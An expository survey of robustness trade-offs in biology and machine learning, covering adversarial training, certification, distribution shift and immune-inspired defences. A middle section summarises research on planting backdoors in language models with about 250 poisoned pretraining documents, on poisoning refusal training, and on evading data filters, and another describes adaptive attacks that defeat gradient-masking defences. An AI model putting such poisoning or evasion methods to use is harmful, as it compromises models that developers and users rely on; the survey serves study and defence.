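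In *Multifunctionality and Robustness Trade-Offs in Model Genetic Circuits*, Martin and Wagner (2008) simulated circuits of genes that switch one another on and off. A circuit performs a function if it goes from a given starting pattern of gene activity to a given final one. Martin and Wagner measured a function's robustness as the fraction of single changes to a circuit's connections that left that function intact. With six genes, about 59 billion circuits on average could perform one chosen function, but only about 20 million could perform two. Yet among circuits that performed both, those more robust in one function were no less robust in the other, and sometimes slightly more so. These circuits were a sample of all those that worked, not the most robust ones, so the result does not rule out a trade-off among the most robust circuits.

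*Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* found that higher yields of ethanol and cell mass went with lower robustness, while faster growth went with higher robustness. The paper suggests that natural selection has optimised growth rate in many environments, but not yields. If so, the trade-offs appeared in the less optimised traits, the opposite of what Kitano's argument would lead us to expect. But correlations like these do not show what the best possible cell could achieve. If some cells are healthier than others, they may do better on both measures even if the best possible cell would face a trade-off.

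Evolution can also create a tradeoff where no physical limit requires one. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which one trait performs a task and another protects it from disturbances. Better protection makes flaws in the protected trait less harmful, so selection against them weakens, and the trait often becomes less demanding to maintain and less effective.

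### Accuracy and robustness in classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have had a similar dispute about classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The main defence is adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly searches for the most harmful small change to each training example and trains the model on the altered version. Models trained this way are harder to fool but usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

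Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss can be unavoidable. In their toy model, each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

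Suppose there are 900 independent, normally distributed weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the class. Each feature has the correct sign only 54% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, so it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class, which is only a fifth of a feature's standard deviation, the mean changes sign and the average is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

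A classifier could rely on the strong feature instead, which a shift of 0.2 cannot reverse. It would then be right 95% of the time with or without the attack. By the theorem, no classifier can do much better on ordinary data without becoming fragile. After the attack, a typical example looks exactly like an ordinary example from the other class whose strong feature is misleading, and only 5% of ordinary examples are misleading in this way. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all examples, and so on at most a fifth of the misleading ones. It therefore puts at least four fifths of the attacked examples in the wrong class, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%. More data cannot help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distributions.

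However, adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there is little training data. Tsipras and colleagues observed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the altered examples served as extra data. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not resemble the toy model. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can withstand every change smaller than r by choosing the class of the nearest possible unaltered image, because an altered image is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues then looked for the closest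 pairs of images with different labels.

| Dataset | Size of a typical attack | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

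Once they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, every gap was more than twice the size of the attack. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these tasks.

The theorem is correct, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because data from the toy model would pass the same test even though the trade-off is certain there. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 900 weak features, even the closest pair from different classes would typically differ by about 3 in some feature, far more than the 0.4 required. The theorem requires gaps between all possible images of different classes, but the measurements cover only a finite sample, and in high-dimensional data almost all sampled points are far apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying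 distribution.

Their experiments on training are more persuasive. The most robust methods did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap and improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. The models without dropout were evidently not at their optimum, so Kitano's point applies to them too.

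Human vision is another reason to think that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since small changes to the pixels rarely fool people. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an unrealistic amount of data.

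Recent work has not settled whether robustness must reduce accuracy on real images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that greater robustness still often lowers ordinary accuracy, although additional unlabelled data can reduce this effect. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. That may be true of image classifiers, but it cannot explain the toy model, where the limit applies to classifiers of any complexity.

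*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in one setting, adversarial training with unlimited data either lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount or does not lower it, depending on a parameter of the problem.

Making a classifier robust to attack can lower its ordinary accuracy, as a small example shows. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to predict the class from the feature's sign, whether or not an attacker can shift the feature by 0.5, so robustness requires no loss of ordinary accuracy. Now add an independent feature with a mean of 0.3 or −0.3 and the same standard deviation. Using both features raises ordinary accuracy from 84.1% to 85.2%. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 can reverse the sign of the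 added feature's mean, and using that feature then lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 66.3%.

### When a trade-off is forced

These results support the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable when two goals compete for a resource that cannot increase and that the system already uses as well as it can. The resource may be a budget, as with the two accidents, or a particular feedback loop's capacity to suppress disturbances. In the toy classifier, it is the information that the attacker cannot reverse.

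The trade-off can disappear when that limit changes. If the toy examples had three strong features instead of one, each correct 95% of the time and independent of the others, a majority vote would be right 99.3% of the time. Shifting every feature by 0.2 would not change the vote, so the attack would not reduce accuracy. In practice, this might mean giving a model another sensor. As with the stem cells, the improvement has a downside, but it may be greater use of money or energy instead of a new weakness.

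We cannot tell from this evidence how often such a limit forces a trade-off in real systems, because Mitchell and colleagues searched for a weakness in yeast and Chandra and colleagues chose a process already known to oscillate. For a given system, an engineer or biologist has to identify which quantity is fixed and check whether any of it is being wasted.

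## What tests of machine-learning models measure

The dispute over accuracy and robustness in classifiers is hard to settle partly because a robustness score depends on the test used. Researchers mostly test robustness to three disturbances: adversarial examples; distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use; and data poisoning, which plants harmful examples in the training data. The table describes a typical test for each.

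| Disturbance | Target | Range | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Share of correct predictions | Data from named new sources, such as other hospitals | A stated drop in accuracy |
| Adversarial examples | Label of each test image | Every change of at most 8/255 to each colour value | None: the label must stay correct |
| Data poisoning | Text the model writes after a secret trigger phrase | A stated number of planted documents | A stated rise in how garbled the text is |

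Colour values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so 8/255 is eight steps, a change that people barely notice.

### Distribution shift

Developers usually measure accuracy on test data that they set aside before training. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain when this figure can be trusted. The N test examples must be a random sample from the same source as the future data, and the developer must not have used them to choose the model. A standard bound then limits the chance that the measured accuracy is wrong by more than δ to

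2e^(−2Nδ²).

With 10,000 test examples, the chance that a model's error rate on the test differs from its expected error rate on future data by more than two percentage points is below 0.1%. This bound does not apply when the future data come from a different source than the test examples.

A model can score well on such a test by learning a shortcut. Suppose a model recognises cows largely by the grass around them, and correctly identifies 98% of cows on grass but only 40% of cows elsewhere. Its accuracy is 95.1% if 95% of the pictures show grass, but 69% if only half do.

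To test for distribution shift, researchers collect labelled data from a new source and compare the model's accuracy on the old and new data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original. In WILDS, a set of benchmarks from 2021, a standard model for detecting tumours in tissue images was about 93% accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data and about 70% accurate at a new one.

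These figures cover only the shifts that somebody collected. Each benchmark uses its own set of shifts, so no single score measures overall progress. Some shifts are impossible to collect in advance. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A model can also cause a shift, for example when loan applicants learn what improves their chances with a bank's model and change their applications. Grote and colleagues conclude that making a model robust to distribution shift usually takes trial and error, with outside data, expert knowledge and repeated retraining.

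Measuring accuracy also requires correct labels for the new data, which may be expensive. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, propose a measure that needs no labels, and report that it distinguishes between models better than accuracy does. Such a measure could help monitor a model in use, but it cannot show whether the predictions are right.

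### Adversarial training as a game

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack when testing a model. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If each value is randomly raised or lowered by 8/255, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.02. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, each by the same 8/255, changes the total by 0.96.

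In mathematical terms, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of ℓ(θ, z, y) ],

where x is a training image, y its correct label, U(x) the set of allowed alterations of x, and ℓ the loss, a measure of the model's error. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, call the part in square brackets the adversarial loss. In their version it is 1 if any allowed alteration gets the wrong label and 0 otherwise. This is the same kind of game as in robust control. The criterion is a worst case for each image but an average over images.

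In practice, a training program repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the error.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction, and pull back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

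For a neural network, this search may miss the worst alteration, and so may the attacks researchers use for testing. The accuracy measured under these attacks is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

Even a perfect search would not make robust learning easy. According to Ashtiani and colleagues, the best general method known may need a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the complexity of the set of classifiers under consideration. They avoid this by requiring only that their method do nearly as well against changes of size r as the best classifier in the set does against slightly larger changes. The number of examples needed then grows only in proportion to the complexity. Their method trains a classifier against the larger changes, then labels each input by a majority vote of that classifier's labels for nearby inputs.

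### The leading scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of the leaderboard's models in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Images and largest change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.60% | 75.28% |
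| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in Euclidean distance | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks with changes of up to 8/255 therefore change the classification of about 18% of all test images from correct to incorrect. Making the models robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, by averages of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design.

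All four leading models date from 2024, as do the newest models Bunzel found on the leaderboard. The table shows the best entries as of mid-2026, but not what a developer could now achieve with more data and larger models.

### Attackers who know the defence

The leading scores may also be too high. All four models use MeanSparse, a step added after training that replaces values of a network's internal features with their average when they are close to it. RobustBench lists a second result for the CIFAR-100 model, from an attack adapted to this step.

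| CIFAR-100 model | Standard attack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| Same model with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to add about two points under the standard attack, but the model with MeanSparse does slightly worse than the original under the adapted attack. The scores of the other three leaders could contain a similar error.

The standard attack probably works poorly because MeanSparse flattens part of the network's response. Where the response is flat, the gradient is zero, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. An attacker who knows about the flattening can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step, then test the resulting image on the real model.

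Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this technique in 2018. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients hard to use. Their adapted attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Researchers have since found that many defences for language models also stop a fixed list of attacks but fail when attackers adapt to them.

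A defence needs to be tested by an attacker who knows its design, because an uninformed attacker may miss harmful changes within the allowed range. Hiding the design may delay an attack, but it does not remove the changes that fool the model. The defender also has to commit to a design first, and an attacker can then study it for as long as necessary. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the resulting cycle, in which each new defence prompts a new attack.

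### Certifying a prediction

A certificate ends this cycle for a limited set of attacks by proving that no change within a given distance alters a model's prediction. One widely used method is randomised smoothing. Given any classifier f, it makes many noisy copies of an input x and returns the label that f chooses most often. In the notation of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the smoothed classifier g is

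g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c),

where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Cullen and colleagues give the certified radius as

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. No change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the label.

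The proof works because moving the image also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The most fragile f with these probabilities has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even for this f, after a movement of length r the original label still has a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ).

This is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 50% only at 0.64.

A radius of 0.64 is fairly small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of about 3/255 in each. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, and certifying that distance with the same noise would require p₁ to be about 99.97%. Stronger noise increases the radius for given probabilities but makes the images harder to classify.

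Smoothing is also slow, because the certifier has to estimate the probabilities from samples. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the certifier can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 10,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius is 1.6. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing requires running the model thousands to tens of thousands of times per image, and its small remaining chance of a false certificate makes it unsuitable where security is critical.

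*LipNeXt* instead uses networks that limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. If the gap between two labels' scores can change by at most L per unit of distance, and the winning label leads by m, then no change to the input smaller than m/L can alter the label. For example, a lead of 0.6 and a limit of 2 give a radius of 0.3. This method needs no sampling and has no chance of error. Cullen and colleagues add that it can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it works with fewer kinds of network and often gives smaller radii.

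The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, measuring the radius as the sum of the changes to all colour values. The best earlier method in the comparison, from 2020, certifies 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, 43.7% at 2 and 29.2% at 3. If the underlying model has not trained on noisy images, the same method certifies only about 10%, which a model could match by assigning one of the ten labels to every image. The paper reports that its own method has higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times as fast.

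These percentages are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. A distance of 3 allows three colour values to switch from 0 to 1, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 96.

### What a certificate leaves out

Within its radius, a certificate holds against every attacker, including one who knows everything about the model. But it does not show that the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and chooses one particular label 75% of the time. With σ at 0.5, the formula above gives every image a certified radius of 0.34.

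An image can also receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it. If an altered stop sign lies well inside the region that a model labels as a speed limit, the certificate certifies the wrong label. It doesn't show whether the image was altered. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns which distances are not worth searching.

Most certificates also cover only small changes to individual values. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change many colour values by large amounts, so the altered picture usually falls outside the certified radius. A certificate for changes to inputs does not cover poisoned training data either.

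Cullen and colleagues conclude that certification methods currently provide no reliable, useful information except that some inputs have no certificate. This is reasonable for a single input whose true label nobody knows, but too pessimistic for a labelled test set. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the radius, apart from the small sampling error in smoothing. Accuracy under the attacks actually tried is an upper limit, and the true figure lies between the two.

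### 250 poisoned documents

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents hoping that a model will learn from them. One aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so they can miss the backdoor.

Researchers had usually expressed the size of such an attack as a percentage of the training data. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether this percentage determines whether an attack succeeds (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens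 (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They used three amounts of poison and ran each combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team tested the models on 300 new texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and the team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

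The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in several smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. Another experiment poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

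One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against the association the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

### Guarantees stated as a fraction

This result is a problem for any guarantee against backdoors that allows a fixed fraction of bad data, as Huber's contamination model does in statistics. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The smallest model withstood 100 documents, or about 0.0014% of its text, so the largest failed at roughly a ninth of the fraction that the smallest withstood.

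If a developer set a contamination limit of 0.001% based on results from the small model, the largest model's training set could contain about 1,500 poisoned documents, six times as many as the attack needed. If the required number stays constant, any fixed percentage becomes unsafe once the training set is large enough. A guarantee against backdoors should therefore specify a number of documents as well as a fraction.

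The theorems about robust estimation are still correct, but they only limit the error in an average, and 250 documents hardly affect a model's average behaviour. A backdoor changes the model's response to one rare phrase, and that change does not show up in an average over ordinary text.

A fraction is still a natural measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and tested them on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

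Δ = Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. If the training objective varied smoothly with ε near its optimum, a would normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but also discards some of that information.

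In the 250-document study, models learned to write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the team did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that some backdoors survive further training on clean data, more strongly in larger models.

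Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. This differs from adversarial examples, where the attacker moves last. But the advantage depends on the defender finding a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens, and an attacker who knows the filters can write documents to get past them.

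### When robustness everywhere is impossible

Robust and certified accuracy are shares of a test set. A stronger requirement would be that a model is robust at every realistic input. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that no useful classifier can meet one natural version of this requirement. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The realistic inputs form a connected space, which means that any realistic image can change gradually into any other without passing through an unrealistic one.
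- If a model gives an input a trustworthy classification, it gives the same classification to every realistic input within a fixed radius ε.

It follows that the model gives each trustworthy classification either to every input or to none.

To see why, suppose that the classification "this is a 2" is trustworthy, and that the model gives it to one image but not to another. Because the space is connected, a chain of realistic images links the two, with each less than ε from the next. The model classifies the first image as a 2, so by the second assumption it must also classify the next one as a 2. The same reasoning applies at every step, so it must classify the last image as a 2, which contradicts the supposition that it does not. If the path between the images is 10 units long and ε is 0.1, 101 steps are enough.

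The proof does not depend on how the model works, so avoiding its conclusion requires changing an assumption, not training the model better.

The radius could vary with the input, so that images near a boundary need only a small one. Hornischer shows that useful classifications are then possible, but the requirement becomes too weak. A typical neural network computes a score that varies continuously with the image, and might classify the image as a stop sign when the score exceeds 0.9. Every image above that threshold has some neighbourhood in which the score stays above it, so the stop-sign classification counts as robust however badly the network was trained. Setting a minimum radius would rule out neighbourhoods too small to be useful, but the theorem would then apply again. A more practical option is to report how many inputs are robust at each radius, as certified accuracy does.

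Another option is to require only that most nearby inputs keep the classification, for example with a probability above 70% under random noise. Hornischer considers this a promising compromise and shows that it permits some classifications that vary between inputs. In his example with two inputs, a model robustly gives a label to one and withholds it from the other, but not robustly. Inputs near a boundary between classes must still fail the requirement if the noise is normally distributed. The probabilities then shift gradually as the image changes, so the probability of a 2 cannot exceed 70% on one side of the boundary while the probability of a 7 exceeds 70% immediately across it.

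A model could also abstain. Cullen and colleagues describe a form of certification in which two inputs within a distance ε must receive the same label unless the model abstains on at least one of them. Along the chain, the answers could then go from 2 to "no answer" to 7, if the zone without an answer is wide enough. A small change may turn a 2 into an abstention, but must never turn one label into another. This requirement is weaker than Hornischer's, so it does not contradict his theorem. Abstaining suits a medical model that can refer difficult scans to a doctor. It is less helpful in a moving car, where an attacker may do enough harm by making the model abstain. If most inputs lie close to a boundary, the model will also abstain most of the time.

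Finally, the realistic inputs may not be connected. Hornischer's more general result groups inputs into clusters in which a chain of steps, each shorter than ε, links every pair. A trustworthy classification must be constant within each cluster but can differ between clusters. If every realistic image of a 2 is at least ε from every realistic image of another digit, a perfect classifier can satisfy the theorem. If an attacker can submit unrealistic images, the required gap rises to 2ε.

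Yang and colleagues measured gaps between classes of photographs that are large enough, in principle, for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, but they measured only a finite sample. Handwritten digits are probably not completely separated, since anyone can draw a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7. Such a shape has no correct label, so a model could reasonably decline to label it.

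## Experiments that carry methods from one field to another

A T cell, much like an image classifier, has to sort what it meets into two classes, and an opponent may be trying to fool it. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2019) applied a standard attack on classifiers to models of the cell's decision, then used a defence from the cell to protect a neural network. Other researchers have built defences for machine-learning models from immune memory, robust statistics and control theory. Whether such a transfer works depends largely on whether the new field meets the conditions that made the method work in its original field.

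### How weak signals can silence a T cell

T cells examine molecules, called ligands, on the surfaces of other cells. Most ligands come from the body itself, but a few may come from a pathogen. To a first approximation, a T cell distinguishes foreign ligands from the body's own by binding time, which is how long a ligand stays attached to a receptor. The cell should respond to even a few ligands that stay longer than a threshold, and ignore any number that leave sooner. However, it cannot time each ligand separately, because it senses only totals, such as the number of receptors in a certain chemical state.

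Part of the solution is kinetic proofreading. After a ligand binds, the receptor goes through a series of chemical steps, and it starts again if the ligand leaves. The number of receptors that reach step n is proportional to Lτⁿ, where L is the number of ligands and τ is their binding time. Doubling the binding time therefore puts 16 times as many receptors at step 4. But 16 times as many ligands with the original binding time would have the same effect, so proofreading alone can't distinguish more ligands from longer binding.

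Adaptive proofreading removes the effect of quantity. Receptors at an earlier step, m, switch off an enzyme that the final step, N, requires. The output is then proportional to

T = Lτᴺ / Lτᵐ = τᴺ⁻ᵐ,

and L cancels out. This is an incoherent feed-forward loop, the kind of circuit that can also produce exact adaptation without feedback. For a mixture of ligands the formula becomes

T = Σ kᵢLᵢτᵢᴺ / Σ kᵢLᵢτᵢᵐ,

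where kᵢ is the rate at which each kind binds. The quantities no longer cancel, so ligands below the threshold can pull the output down and hide the ones that matter. Biologists call this antagonism, and experimenters have observed it in T cells, in mast cells and in the sense of smell.

### Attacking the cell like a classifier

In the simplest version of the model, N is 1 and m is 0, so T is the average binding time, weighted by the binding rates. Rademaker and colleagues attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which is related to the search used in adversarial training but takes only one step. The method changes every input by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the score. The inputs are pixels in the case of an image, and the binding rate and binding time at each receptor in the case of the cell.

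Suppose that 300 ligands with a binding time of 1 and a rate of 1 occupy receptors, that another 30,000 receptors are free, and that the attack changes each input by 0.01. The 300 binding times fall to 0.99, and every free receptor acquires a ligand with a rate of 0.01 and a binding time of 0.01. The average becomes

(300 × 0.99 + 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) / (300 + 30,000 × 0.01) = (297 + 3) / 600 = 0.5.

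A change of 0.01 halves the response because it occurs at 30,000 receptors at once. The weak ligands act like the many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy classifier. Biologists had already proposed a similar explanation for antagonism in mast cells, in which weakly bound ligands tie up an enzyme that more strongly bound ones need. The attack therefore reproduced a known effect.

With N = 2 and m = 1, the same attack lowers the response by only 2%, because proofreading gives very short bindings little weight. Other ligands can still stop the cell from responding. The table shows the formula's results for 100 ligands that bind for 10 seconds, with a threshold of 4 seconds, when 20,000 ligands that bind equally often but for less time are added. The cell responds when the result is above 1.

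| Binding time of the added ligands | Output ÷ threshold output (N = 1, m = 0) | Output ÷ threshold output (N = 4, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.04 | 6.1 |
| 1 second | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| 3 seconds | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Rademaker and colleagues found that N = 4 and m = 2 best matched the shape of measured T-cell responses. With these values, the weakest ligands have almost no inhibitory effect, while ligands that bind for 3 seconds stop the cell from responding. This agrees with earlier experiments, in which the strongest antagonists of T cells had binding times just below the threshold.

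The team then ran the attack in many small steps. They began with 3,000 foreign ligands just above the threshold and 7,000 of the body's own, and changed only the binding times below the threshold. The attack silenced the cell almost immediately when m was less than 2, but took 1,000 to 10,000 times as many steps when m was more than 2.

The change of regime at m = 2 comes from the weakest ligands. A ligand with a very short binding time t lowers the output by an amount proportional to tᵐ, so each step of the attack lengthens t by an amount proportional to tᵐ⁻¹. Leaving out constants, raising t from 0.01 to 1 takes an attack of about 1 unit of time if m is 1, 4.6 if m is 2 and 99 if m is 3. As the starting value of t approaches zero, the attack's duration stays finite for m below 2 but grows without limit for m of 2 or more. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore gets stuck when m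 is 2 or more, but the last row of the table shows that one large step avoids this problem. A flat gradient does not guarantee robustness in a cell, just as it does not in a classifier.

### A filter for handwritten digits

For the return journey, from biology to machine learning, Rademaker and colleagues turned proofreading into a filter for images. Each pixel has a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the filter replaces it with

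xᴺ / (xᴺ + θᴺ),

where N was 5 and θ was 0.5 in the main example. They trained a small network, with four neurons in its hidden layer, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack that changed each pixel by 0.2 fooled the network, and the filter removed most of the effect.

The formula shows why. A black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.2 comes out at 0.01. A white pixel that the attacker lowers to 0.8 comes out at 0.91, compared with 0.97 for an unaltered one. These limits hold even if the attacker knows the filter. But the filter magnifies changes to grey pixels. For example, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.25 and 0.71. Handwritten digits contain few grey pixels but photographs contain many, so the filter would probably do more harm than good on photographs.

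Rademaker and colleagues also attacked the defended network. They first added a second defence, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. They then turned pixels fully black or white, starting with those that most affected the score, until the label changed. Many of the resulting images no longer clearly showed the original digit, so the team argued that the mistakes were understandable. However, they had selected examples in which the attack needed to change about 20 or more of the 784 pixels. Changing a single pixel fooled some of their networks on some images, but the team set these cases aside as uninformative.

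The transfer from machine learning to biology is more convincing than the reverse. It explains in one framework why very weak ligands are the best antagonists in some cells and near-threshold ligands are the best in others. The attack also has a plausible natural counterpart, since some researchers think that HIV escapes T cells by producing antagonists. The filter has been shown to work only for distinguishing between two digits. Even in the cell, Rademaker and colleagues report, the defence cannot prevent all antagonism if all receptors are equivalent and the cell distinguishes ligands regardless of their quantity.

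### Artificial immune systems

Computer scientists have borrowed from immunology since the 1990s. In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues copied the way the thymus removes T cells that react to the body. Their program generated random strings of symbols as detectors and discarded any that matched the computer's normal data. If a remaining detector later matched something, the data had changed, perhaps because of a virus. This method, called negative selection, needs no examples of attacks.

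The method can take a lot of computation, though. Suppose a random detector has a 1% chance of matching any given string. About 230 independent detectors are then enough to catch a changed string 90% of the time. To end up with 230, the program has to generate about 630 candidates if there are 100 normal strings to avoid, and more than five million if there are 1,000.

In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues describe a 1996 system that learned how programs normally behave and reported unfamiliar patterns. Its successor in 2000, process Homeostasis, reduced false alarms by imitating the second signal that T cells need before they activate. Schrom and colleagues count these systems as successes but note that they are decades old. In 2002, however, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker who knew how process Homeostasis worked could evade it. They rewrote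 an existing attack so that its requests to the operating system followed a normal-looking sequence.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RAILS*, applied ideas from the adaptive immune system to image classifiers. Their method treats an input image as an antigen and a population of stored and generated images as B cells:

1. For each class, find the training images most similar to the input, as measured by the network's internal features.
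2. Make copies with random changes, and combine pairs of images from the same class.
3. Favour the images most similar to the input when producing the next generation, and repeat.
4. Let the most similar 5% of the final population vote on the label.

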